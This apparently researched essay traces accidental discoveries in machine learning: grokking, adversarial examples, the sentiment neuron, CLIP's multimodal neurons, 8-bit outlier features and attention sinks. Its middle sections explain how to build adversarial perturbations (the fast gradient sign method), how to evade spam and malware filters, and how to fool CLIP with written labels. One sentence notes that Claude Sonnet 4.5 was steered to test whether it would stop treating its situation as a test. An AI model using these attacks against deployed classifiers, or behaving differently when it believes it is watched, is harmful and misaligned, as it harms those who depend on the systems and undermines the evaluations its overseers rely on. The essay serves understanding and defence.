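Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI team's million-step run had none. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, looked at how networks turn scores into a loss. The usual function, softmax, gives the right answer the probability

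p = e^(score of right answer) / (sum of e^(score) over all answers),

and the loss is −ln p. Suppose the right answer scores 2 and its only rival 0. Then p is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the network doubles both scores, to 4 and 0, it gives exactly the same answers, but the loss falls to 0.02. Prieto and colleagues found that after a network has memorised its data, most of each training step goes into inflating the scores like this, which leaves little for finding a better method.

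The inflation can also stop learning completely. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and once the right answer's score is about 17 points higher than the wrong answer's, the wrong answer's term is lost to rounding. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and that example contributes almost nothing more to training. When the researchers replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without any weight decay. When they instead removed the score-inflating part of each step, networks generalised without the long wait.

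This helps explain an apparent conflict between the earlier papers. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay when they trained on half of the equations, but Nanda and colleagues, who trained on 30%, did not. Prieto's team found that the rounding errors begin sooner with less data, sometimes before accuracy on unseen sums starts to rise.

Three papers from 2026 found that grokking happens only under narrow conditions. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, tiny networks of 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10. They grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0, the strength the OpenAI team normally used on its larger network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* also found that only a narrow range of weight decay works for addition modulo 97. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* explains the delay by comparing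 the time a network takes to memorise with the time it takes to generalise. It found that the range of network sizes that consistently grok shrinks as the modulus grows. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no size tested produced a delay in all ten runs.

*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) argues that existing methods do not settle when and why grokking occurs, then offers its own account. That criticism seems too pessimistic about modular addition, where researchers can now produce or remove the delay at will, but it is fairer about other tasks.

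### Is it an artefact?

The obvious objection is that grokking is a curiosity of toy problems. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, call it an "edge case" of no practical concern to people who train frontier models. Most demonstrations use small algorithmic datasets, and the effect weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers have produced it with other kinds of data, but mainly by starting the network with much larger weights than usual. *Omnigrok* (2022), an early attempt, found grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and the setup was not standard.

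Prieto and colleagues found further evidence for the objection. Networks usually receive each number modulo 113 as a list of 113 digits, all zero except one. They instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, which makes memorising harder, and accuracy on training and test data then rose together. The sums were the same, so the usual delay in test accuracy came from the encoding.

Jeffares and van der Schaar also point out that grokking looks more dramatic on a plot of accuracy than on a plot of loss. This is only partly convincing, because the test loss also dropped suddenly in the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied.

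Grokking seems unlikely in large language models, because most are trained on each piece of text only about once and don't spend long repeating examples they have already memorised. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for it in ten saved copies of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers published its training history. They did not find the classic pattern, in which a model memorises most of its data and later improves on most tests at once. They then grouped the training texts by when the loss on them had settled, and paired each group with similar benchmark questions. In the pairs they show, accuracy rose some time after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material.

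OLMoE sends each word through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks, and the routes that different texts took grew more alike while the loss stayed flat. This similarity tracked the model's benchmark results, so it may be an internal progress measure that works at a realistic scale. The evidence for grokking itself is weaker, partly because the researchers grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, which builds some of the sudden rise into the graphs. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that each copy of the model was fine-tuned before its tests, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from the original training.

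Muckatira's team trained its own, much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The team separated examples whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. For five of the six grammatical patterns that qualified for the test, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones, by a margin that random splits of the examples rarely matched. The delay is real, but all of it fits within 2,000 training steps, and the team calls it only an analogue of grokking.

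Robustness may also improve late in training. Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues at Rice University tested image networks on pictures altered very slightly to fool them. Communications of the ACM reports that the networks' accuracy on these pictures jumped long into training, although nobody had seen grokking in such networks on ordinary test images. A language model trained on Shakespeare behaved similarly. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that some desirable qualities keep improving after ordinary test results level off, but they consider this an extension of the original idea of grokking.

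The objection could weaken if training practice changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking is relevant because developers are running out of high-quality human text and might gain from training longer on what they have. For now, the case that large models develop abilities late and abruptly rests on analogy and on these weaker forms of delay.

### Karpathy's winter break

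At least one other researcher had already had a similar accident. In his April 2019 guide, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Andrej Karpathy advises readers to keep training when the test loss seems to be levelling off, because networks go on improving for an "unintuitively long time". He had once accidentally left a model training over the winter break, and when he returned in January it was state of the art.

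Karpathy saw that this was useful and turned it into a tip. He does not describe the model or its learning curve, so it may not have been grokking. A model that goes from good to excellent over a few weeks is a pleasant surprise, but practitioners were already used to small late gains. It is much harder to explain the network in OpenAI's famous graph as ordinary slow improvement, because it went from chance to near perfection on a problem with exact answers after its test loss had been rising until around step 100,000.

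Power and colleagues mention another possible precursor, a 2015 paper by Arvind Neelakantan and others with a "grok-like" learning curve. They argue that the curve reflected difficulty fitting the training data, which is a different problem from failing on new examples.

### What the case says for each view

The discovery itself best fits the goal-directed view. Burda and Edwards wanted to know how many examples a network needs, so they held some sums out of training and kept measuring accuracy on them. Without those measurements, the forgotten run would not have revealed grokking. The follow-up also stayed close to the original question, since much of the 2022 paper charts how much data and training each operation requires.

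Nanda's later work on grokking better supports the case for undirected exploration. He was working independently at the time. By his own account, he took up the puzzle on holiday because he could not stop thinking about it, and worked out its relevance to alignment afterwards. His work became the part of the grokking research most relevant to safety. He was well prepared for it, though, because he had learned to reverse-engineer transformers while working with Anthropic's interpretability team.

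The value of discovering grokking is open to dispute. Jeffares and van der Schaar think that studying oddities like grokking is useful mainly for its by-products, and they cite Prieto's more stable replacement for softmax as an example. On that view, much of the credit belongs to people who used grokking to investigate something more general.

The discovery required little, which gives the inevitability view some support. The experiments run quickly on a single graphics processor. With weight decay and a suitable amount of data, networks generalised late but still within the 100,000 steps that the OpenAI team normally allowed, so another group studying small arithmetic tasks could have found grokking without forgetting to stop a run. Karpathy's experience suggests that overlong runs were not rare either. But his accident did not lead him to grokking, because he lacked a task on which the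 change would have been unmistakable.

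## Adversarial examples and their delayed publication

In 2011 Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found that he could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. He thought the effect deserved a paper, but he and his colleagues did not publish one until December 2013. Researchers now call an input deliberately changed in this way an adversarial example.

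The paper prompted a surge of research. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years.

### What Szegedy was looking for

In an interview published by the data company Scale AI, Szegedy told its founder, Alexandr Wang, that the adversarial examples had been lying in his drawer "for more than a year, or almost two years". He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like *Blind Spots in Neural Networks*, but he was "too lazy" to write it. Then Wojciech Zaremba of New York University suggested a joint paper about odd properties of neural networks. Other contributors dropped out, some because they decided their material was not interesting enough, and adversarial examples came to fill most of the paper. Szegedy said that if he had known this would happen, he would have written about them with Zaremba alone, or by himself.

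The result was *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Its section on adversarial examples is headed "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", which fits his story about the earlier plan. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he recalls that his first written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher. The e-mail shows that people were discussing the discovery well before the paper came out, though it does not prove that Szegedy made it in 2011.

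Szegedy says he already had the adversarial examples and did not find them through the experiment on single units inside a network that begins the paper. By his account, the two topics ended up in one paper because Zaremba was collecting oddities.

Szegedy did not tell Wang what he had been trying to do in 2011, so the best evidence comes from other people's summaries of Goodfellow's talks. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team wanted to interpret and visualise what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest changes to an image that would make the network misclassify it, and expected the background or the object's shape to change. *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), notes on a Stanford lecture, gives a similar account. Szegedy tried to turn a picture of one object into another, and the picture changed so little that the result looked like a bug.

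These two summaries agree, but they count as one source because both are based on Goodfellow's account. Chadha's notes place the events in 2013, which conflicts with Szegedy's own date. If the story is right, Szegedy clearly expected that a network that recognises ostriches by their necks and feathers would not call a bus an ostrich until somebody had drawn something like an ostrich on it.

### Single units and random directions

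The first of the paper's two findings concerns how researchers interpret networks. A common method was to collect the images that most activated a single unit in a late layer. If the images had something in common, such as white flowers, researchers concluded that the unit detected that feature.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random mixtures of units. For an image x, let φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on be the activations of the units in a layer. The usual method looks for the images with the largest value of one of these. The team instead chose random numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which together define a direction, and looked for the images with the largest value of

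φ₁(x)v₁ + φ₂(x)v₂ + …

For a layer of three units with activations 2, 0 and 1, and a direction of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, the dot product is 1.8. The images with the highest dot products for random directions seemed to have as much in common as the images that most strongly activated single units. The team concluded that a layer's activations carry meaning as a whole, and that single units are not especially meaningful.

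This evidence depends on people seeing a theme in sets of images. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out this weakness to a reading group there in November 2014. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (Shalizi, 2014), he cites an experiment in which people found themes even in random lists of words. He wanted to know how much meaning they would see in an equally large set of randomly chosen images. Without that comparison, viewers might be supplying the themes themselves in both cases.

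### The smallest change that works

The second finding was the one from Szegedy's drawer. The team took an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and chose a wrong label l. They then looked for the change r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

Here f(x + r) is the label the network gives to the changed image, and ‖r‖ is the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels). The last condition ensures that the result is still a valid image. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so the team minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. They adjusted the weighting to find a small change that still produced that label.

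The method worked on networks trained to recognise photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The paper includes pictures of various objects that the network labelled "ostrich" after changes too small to see. The team stressed that it had chosen the examples at random.

Each of these changes might have exploited a quirk of one network. To test this, the team split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in half and trained three small networks. They made adversarial examples for network A and tested the other two on them. The table shows how often each network was wrong. The size of the change is an average per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

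| Input | Network A | Network B (same half of the data, different layer sizes) | Network C (other half of the data, same layer sizes as A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples made for A, change of about 0.06 | 100% | 26% | 6% |
| The same changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The smallest changes that fooled network A seldom fooled network C, which was trained on entirely different images. Enlarging the changes made them fool C much more often, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Networks trained on different data can therefore be fooled by some of the same changes.

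Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, each so improbable that ordinary test data almost never fall in it. But they thought there were so many pockets that nearly every image is close to one, much as every number is close to a fraction.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. This was a simpler explanation than the one many people had given, which blamed the complicated, nonlinear behaviour of deep networks.

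Suppose somebody wants to raise a linear model's score without changing any input by more than a small amount ε. The best way is to increase every input that has a positive weight by ε and decrease every input that has a negative weight by ε. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and the total rise is

ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

In a model with 1,000 inputs whose weights are all either 0.1 or −0.1, shifting one input by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by only 0.001, but shifting all of them moves it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If the model labels a picture "cat" whenever the score is above zero, a picture that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5 and is labeled a cat. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, typically moving the score by about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03, which is why noise is so much less harmful than a carefully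 chosen change. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the worst shift would move the score by 100 and a random one by about 0.3. People find the effect hard to believe because we have little experience of adding up thousands of small effects.

For a deep network there is no single list of weights to consult, but its slopes serve the same purpose. Gradient descent moves the weights downhill to reduce the loss L. Goodfellow and colleagues left the weights alone, worked out how the loss changes with each pixel, and moved every pixel uphill by the same amount:

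new x = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x).

The sign is +1 or −1, so only the direction of each slope matters. They called this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step, whereas the 2013 method needed a long search. In their best-known example, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary digital image can record, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

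The linear account could also explain the shared blind spots. If any change in roughly the right direction can fool a model, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights, then a change that fools one will often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits for a deep network and giving them to a simple linear classifier. When both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when the deep network was compared with a very different kind of model, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a familiar pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not account for all the shared mistakes.

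*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption behind this account. Many modern networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and the explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. In fact, the path between them crossed many pieces, and tended to cross more than a path in a random direction did. This rules out the assumption in its strict form. But many pieces along a path can slope the same way, so small changes could still add up roughly as Goodfellow and colleagues described.

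### Earlier attacks on spam filters

Computer security researchers had known for years that linear models were easy to fool. Biggio and Roli credit Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek soon afterwards, with showing that a spammer could get past a linear filter by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. The spammer could misspell words that the filter associated with spam or add words typical of legitimate mail. Goodfellow's timeline of the subject, in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), begins with Dalvi's paper.

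*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that these earlier attacks applied only to linear classifiers and a limited class of others, which did not include neural networks. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be safe. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive method succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. They had no rigorous explanation for this robustness but suspected that it came from the model's nonlinearity.

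Biggio and Roli recall reading that paper and wondering what would happen if somebody designed the attack for a nonlinear model. Their solution was to follow the model's gradient, which shows how to change the input to alter the score fastest. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented the method in 2013, a few months before Szegedy's paper appeared. The attack worked against neural networks and against nonlinear support vector machines, a different type of classifier. It also worked when the attacker had to develop it on a substitute model trained on similar data. Šrndić and Laskov, whose conjecture these results helped to refute, were among the co-authors.

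The two groups arrived at gradient-based attacks in the same year. Biggio's group was trying to evade a classifier, while Szegedy's team, by Goodfellow's account, was trying to understand one and was surprised by what it found.

Biggio's group designed their attack to find a confident mistake within a fixed limit on changes, so it did not show how small a change could be. *AdversariaLib* (2016) illustrates the attack with a handwritten 3 that the program alters until a linear classifier labels it a 7. Biggio and Roli defend this approach as the better test of security, because a real attacker wants to succeed and has no reason to change as little as possible. But the invisible changes to photographs alarmed computer vision researchers, since they suggested that networks did not recognize images the way people do.

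The security work then went largely unread by people who studied deep learning. In 2014, Shalizi told his reading group that somebody should try making adversarial examples for a support vector machine, which Biggio's group had done the year before. Biggio and Roli complain that deep learning researchers rediscovered several other known results and that many papers wrongly date the field from 2014. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) still treats the discovery in deep networks as the start of research on adversarial attacks.

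### Defences since the discovery

One defence is to train a network on adversarial examples with the right labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with a digit classifier that had misclassified 89.4% of the examples from their one-step method. Its error rate on such examples fell to 17.9%, but it was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong. Training on random noise hardly helped.

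By 2018 Goodfellow thought the difficulty of defending against adversarial examples came mainly from who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can train on it and usually wins. If the defender must release a model first, the attacker can study it and adapt, which makes defence extremely hard. Some defences had appeared to work only because they hid the gradient from the attacker, without fixing the model's underlying mistakes.

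Goodfellow also compared an undefended ImageNet model with one that used a leading defence but was less accurate on ordinary pictures. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defended model is the better choice only when at least about 7% of the inputs are adversarial. He cautioned that tiny changes to photographs are a convenient problem for basic research but don't realistically represent attacks, since real attackers can use any input they like.

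The problem persisted in 2025. In an interview that the Future of Life Institute featured that March, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google DeepMind known for his attacks on image classifiers, discussed how hard it is to defend neural networks.

### The cost of the delay

Szegedy made his discovery sometime in 2011, two to three years before the paper appeared. Because of the delay, Biggio's group published gradient-based attacks first. The delay may also have led other people to waste some effort. Šrndić and Laskov might have been slower to credit nonlinearity with protecting their detector if they had known that nonlinear image networks were so easy to fool.

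The delay probably set back the field as a whole by less time than it lasted. Goodfellow points out that until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that few researchers would have cared about a strange new kind. The networks that made the finding impressive were also new. The paper's ImageNet pictures used AlexNet, which dates from 2012, so Szegedy could not have shown them in 2011. More than ten years of work after publication did not produce a reliable defence, so starting two years earlier might not have produced one either.

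Szegedy's inaction differs from Kellner's with the floppy-eared rabbits, because Szegedy had pursued his anomaly far enough to plan a paper about it. The usual prescriptions for research, freedom to explore and a question with an expected result, do not address the delay that followed. Szegedy had the freedom and seems to have had the question and the expectation, and his manager favoured publishing. He had no reason to write the paper one month rather than the next until Zaremba asked for contributions.

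He may also have underestimated the importance of his finding. Wang remarked that the 2013 paper presented adversarial examples as a curiosity, whereas people now discuss them mainly as a safety problem. Biggio's group had started from security, so they knew from the outset why the result mattered and had good reason to publish it.

We know about Szegedy's delay only because he eventually published. The colleagues who dropped out of the joint paper also had odd findings, but decided the findings were not interesting enough. Szegedy did not tell Wang what those findings were.

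## Unexpected structure inside trained networks

Szegedy and colleagues concluded in 2013 that single units in a network are not especially meaningful. In 2017 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, helped report an apparent counterexample. A network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews held nearly all its information about whether a review was favourable in one of its 4,096 units.

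### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted a network to learn useful representations of text without labels, which are expensive to collect. Earlier attempts had done worse than networks trained on labelled examples. The team suspected that the training text was part of the cause, since training on novels does little to make a model encode how pleased a customer is with a purchase. They therefore trained their network on 82 million product reviews, which resembled their test material. The network read one character at a time, updated its 4,096 units and predicted the next character. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

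To find out what the network had learned about sentiment, the team ran labelled reviews through it, recorded the final activations, and trained a linear classifier on them, with one weight for each unit (w₁ to w₄₀₉₆). A classifier with 4,096 weights easily overfits a small set of labelled reviews, so the team added a penalty on the size of the weights and minimised

classification loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|),

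where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more common penalty adds up the squares of the weights, which makes a very small weight almost free, so most units keep one. With absolute values, the first sliver of weight costs as much as any later one. A unit that barely helps is not worth that cost, and its weight goes to exactly zero.

The team chose this penalty because it gave better results when labels were scarce, but it also helped reveal a unit that tracked sentiment by itself. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they found the unit after noticing that the classifier used surprisingly few units and looking into it.

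A simple cut-off on that unit correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews from IMDB. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, only 0.58 percentage points more. The planned part of the project also succeeded, as the full set of units scored 91.8% on a standard set of sentences from film reviews, against a previous record of 90.2%.

Radford and colleagues then held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. At +1 it wrote favourable reviews, including one that began "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The test showed that the unit affected what the network wrote. The classifier could not show this, because a unit might track sentiment without affecting the output. Anthropic used the same reasoning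 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the model's activations to see whether it would stop treating its situation as a test.

OpenAI described the team as "very surprised" that the network had learned an interpretable feature. The paper is more restrained, calling the sentiment unit a scaled-up example of units that Karpathy and others had found in 2015, which track the position within a line or whether the text is inside quotation marks. The team could only guess why a single unit came to represent sentiment. Knowing a reviewer's mood helps predict the next words, and this type of network multiplies its units one by one, which may encourage it to give each unit a separate job.

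The unit was less useful on other material. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the classifier's accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by little more than one point as the number of examples grew 10,000-fold. The team thought this was partly because the network, trained on product reviews, had not learned to detect things like hospitality and atmosphere.

### Neurons that can read

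Alec Radford, who led the 2017 work, later developed CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images from the internet with their captions. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov were looking through the images that most strongly activated each unit in the part of CLIP that processes images when they found a unit that responded to Spider-Man. It was active for photographs of the costume, comic-book drawings and pictures of the written word "spider". The contributor notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credit them with this discovery and many similar ones.

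For comparison, the article shows a person-detecting unit from an older image classifier. It responded to photographs of faces but barely to drawings of them or to text. The new units looked more like cells that neuroscientists had reported in 2005. One of those cells responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. The team called the artificial versions multimodal neurons.

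In hindsight, the reason CLIP would develop them is fairly easy to see. Captions name the people and places in a picture, and writing in a picture often contains the same words as the caption. But nobody had set out to teach the image side to read, and Radford was the first to notice that it was learning to. When the team found that CLIP also used written words to classify pictures, he suggested trying to fool it with written words.

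A unit passes a single number to the rest of the network, and that number doesn't show what kind of evidence produced it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a unit in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Dollar signs written over a picture of a dog activated this unit and made the model label the dog a piggy bank. In another example, CLIP's top label for a picture of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After the researchers wrote "pizza" on the picture in eight places, the model gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

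Goh and colleagues measured how often this works on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Before they added any words to the photographs, the classifier built on CLIP labelled 74.2% of them correctly.

| Text added to the picture | Label the text was meant to produce | Share of pictures that got this label |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
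| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The writing changed only about 7–8% of the pixels. The team found the words by examining neurons and searching the ImageNet labels for ones that worked, so these rates are higher than an average word would achieve.

The effect is an unusually simple adversarial example. Szegedy's changes were invisible, but producing them took a computer and access to the network's gradients. A label that says "pizza" is visible, but anybody can write one, and the team fooled the model with handwritten labels on ordinary objects. The attack works only if the model can read, an ability that also makes CLIP more useful.

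Researchers examining individual units also found associations that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI reported a unit for the Middle East that was linked with terrorism, and one for immigration that responded to Latin America.

### The dimensions that broke 8-bit models

The third case began with an attempt to reduce the large amount of memory that large language models need. Storing their numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve that amount, and Tim Dettmers, of the University of Washington and Facebook AI Research, wanted to do this without making the models any worse. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) set out to test increasingly large models to find the size at which existing methods failed, and why.

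An 8-bit whole number can take only a limited set of values, so the usual method stretches or shrinks a list of numbers to fit the range −127 to 127:

stored value = round(127 × x / m),

where m is the largest absolute value in the list. To recover an approximate x, the computer multiplies the stored value by m/127. For the list [0.5, −0.3, 0.2], m is 0.5 and the errors are tiny. Adding a single value of 60 to the list changes m to 60.

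| Original value | Stored, without the 60 | Recovered | Stored, with the 60 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.472 |
| −0.3 | −76 | −0.299 | −1 | −0.472 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 0.201 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | – | – | 127 | 60 |

Storable values are now 60/127, or about 0.47, apart, so the 0.2 rounds to zero and the other two small values become the same size. The 60 is stored exactly. A network repeats this rounding layer after layer, and the errors build up.

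The team measured the damage with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word or word fragment. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely continuations, so lower is better. The columns give model size in number of weights.

| Method | 125 million | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.65 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
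| 8-bit, one scale for the whole table of activations | 87.76 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, separate scale for each row and column multiplied | 35.84 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The team's final method | 25.83 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With ordinary 8-bit rounding, the largest model performed worse than a model half its size. The cause was a handful of internal dimensions, called outlier features, whose values were up to 20 times larger than those in other dimensions. For each 2,048-token passage (a token is a word or part of one), a model with 6.7 billion weights produced about 150,000 outlying values, all in only six dimensions. Giving each token its own rounding scale did not solve the problem, because most tokens had a huge value in the same few dimensions.

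A result like this could easily be a bug, so Dettmers and colleagues looked for the outliers in models trained with three different software packages and ran their analysis in two packages. Setting the outliers to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while doing the same to seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. Deleting the outliers therefore could not solve the problem.

Their solution was to treat the outliers separately. Any dimension containing a value with a magnitude of 6 or more stays in 16 bits, and everything else goes into 8 bits. The computer multiplies each part by its weights and adds the results. Suppose the four values in the example have weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01. The correct answer is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1. Rounding all four values together gives 0.472 − 0.472 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, while rounding only the first three and adding the 0.6 separately gives 1.002.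 (The real method also rounds the weights.) More than 99.9% of the values are still stored in 8 bits, so the method keeps nearly all the memory savings. It cut the memory needed for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, by a factor of 1.96.

The share of layers affected by the outliers jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, but it grew smoothly when the team plotted it against perplexity instead of model size. As with grokking, how abrupt the change looks depends partly on the choice of axes. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale (2023)* asked whether such difficulties come from size itself or from how developers train their models, and noted that the existing evidence was somewhat contradictory.

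Other researchers had already found outlier dimensions in smaller language models, and some had linked them to normalisation or to how often words occur in the training data. The new finding was how these dimensions grow with scale and why this ruins 8-bit rounding. Dettmers's more speculative blog post, *LLM int8 and emergent features* (2022), suggested that transformers use the outlier dimensions to switch off features that are irrelevant in context. He warned readers to treat this explanation sceptically.

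### Attention sinks and massive activations

A year later, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found a related oddity through another engineering failure, described in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to handle conversations of unlimited length. Storing every earlier token takes a lot of memory, and the obvious way to save space is to keep only the most recent ones. But the models' performance collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were dropped. On the text of a book, a Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

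The model's attention heads directed much of their attention to the beginning of the text, so it mattered that some tokens were there, but not which ones. When the team replaced the book's opening words with four line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. The team called the tokens at the beginning attention sinks.

Their explanation starts with softmax, which an attention head uses to convert the scores it gives the available tokens into shares of its attention. The shares must add up to 1, so a head cannot ignore everything. Suppose three tokens are irrelevant and score 0, while the first token in the text scores 5. The first token receives e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁰ + e⁰ + e⁰), or 98% of the attention, and the others get less than 1% each. If the first token drops out of memory, each irrelevant token receives a third. The first token is a convenient place for unwanted attention because every later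 token can see it. The team got models to process 4 million tokens without collapsing by always keeping the first four tokens in memory.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the tokens that attract this attention also have a few extremely large activations. In one Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a layer were this large. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These activations appeared in the same two dimensions whatever the input, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

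When the researchers set these few values to zero in one early layer, the model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set them to their usual averages instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The model evidently needed the values, but they carried almost no information about the text. They worked like the constant b in the formula for a unit's activation. Models trained with explicit constants built into their attention did not need these values.

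Massive activations and outlier features differ slightly, though later papers often treat them as one discovery. An outlier feature is large for many tokens, while a massive activation occurs at very few. Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied Dettmers's definition to two Llama 2 models and found 10 outlier features in one and 25 in the other, none of them in the dimensions with massive activations.

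By 2026 researchers could explain how a massive activation forms. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced it to one or two early blocks of the network whose output in certain dimensions grows roughly as

λ × (s · h)²,

where h is the token's vector of activations, s is one particular direction and λ is unusually large. A token that points along s gets an enormous value, while most tokens barely register. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early layers push it in the same direction almost regardless of what it is. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first. Each later block adds its output to the running total, so the value persists until a block near the end adds its opposite.

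Before each attention step, the network normalises the vector, essentially dividing it by its length. This turns [0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 60] into about [0.008, −0.005, 0.003, 1.000]. Any other token with a 60 in the last place ends up almost identical, losing what distinguished it. This gives the attention heads a stable target that looks the same in every text.

The team trained 7-billion-weight models from scratch, changing one element at a time, to see whether massive activations and attention sinks depend on each other. The sink ratio below measures how common attention sinks are.

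| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function applied to each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only from positions after the first 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

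The second and third designs have many sinks without very large activations, and the last has very large activations but few sinks. So neither requires the other, and removing either one did not make the models worse at predicting text. The gate in the fourth design multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the current token and can be close to zero. This gives the head a direct way to contribute almost nothing, which it had apparently been using the first token to do. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models (2025)* had already reported that such gates eliminate sinks in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

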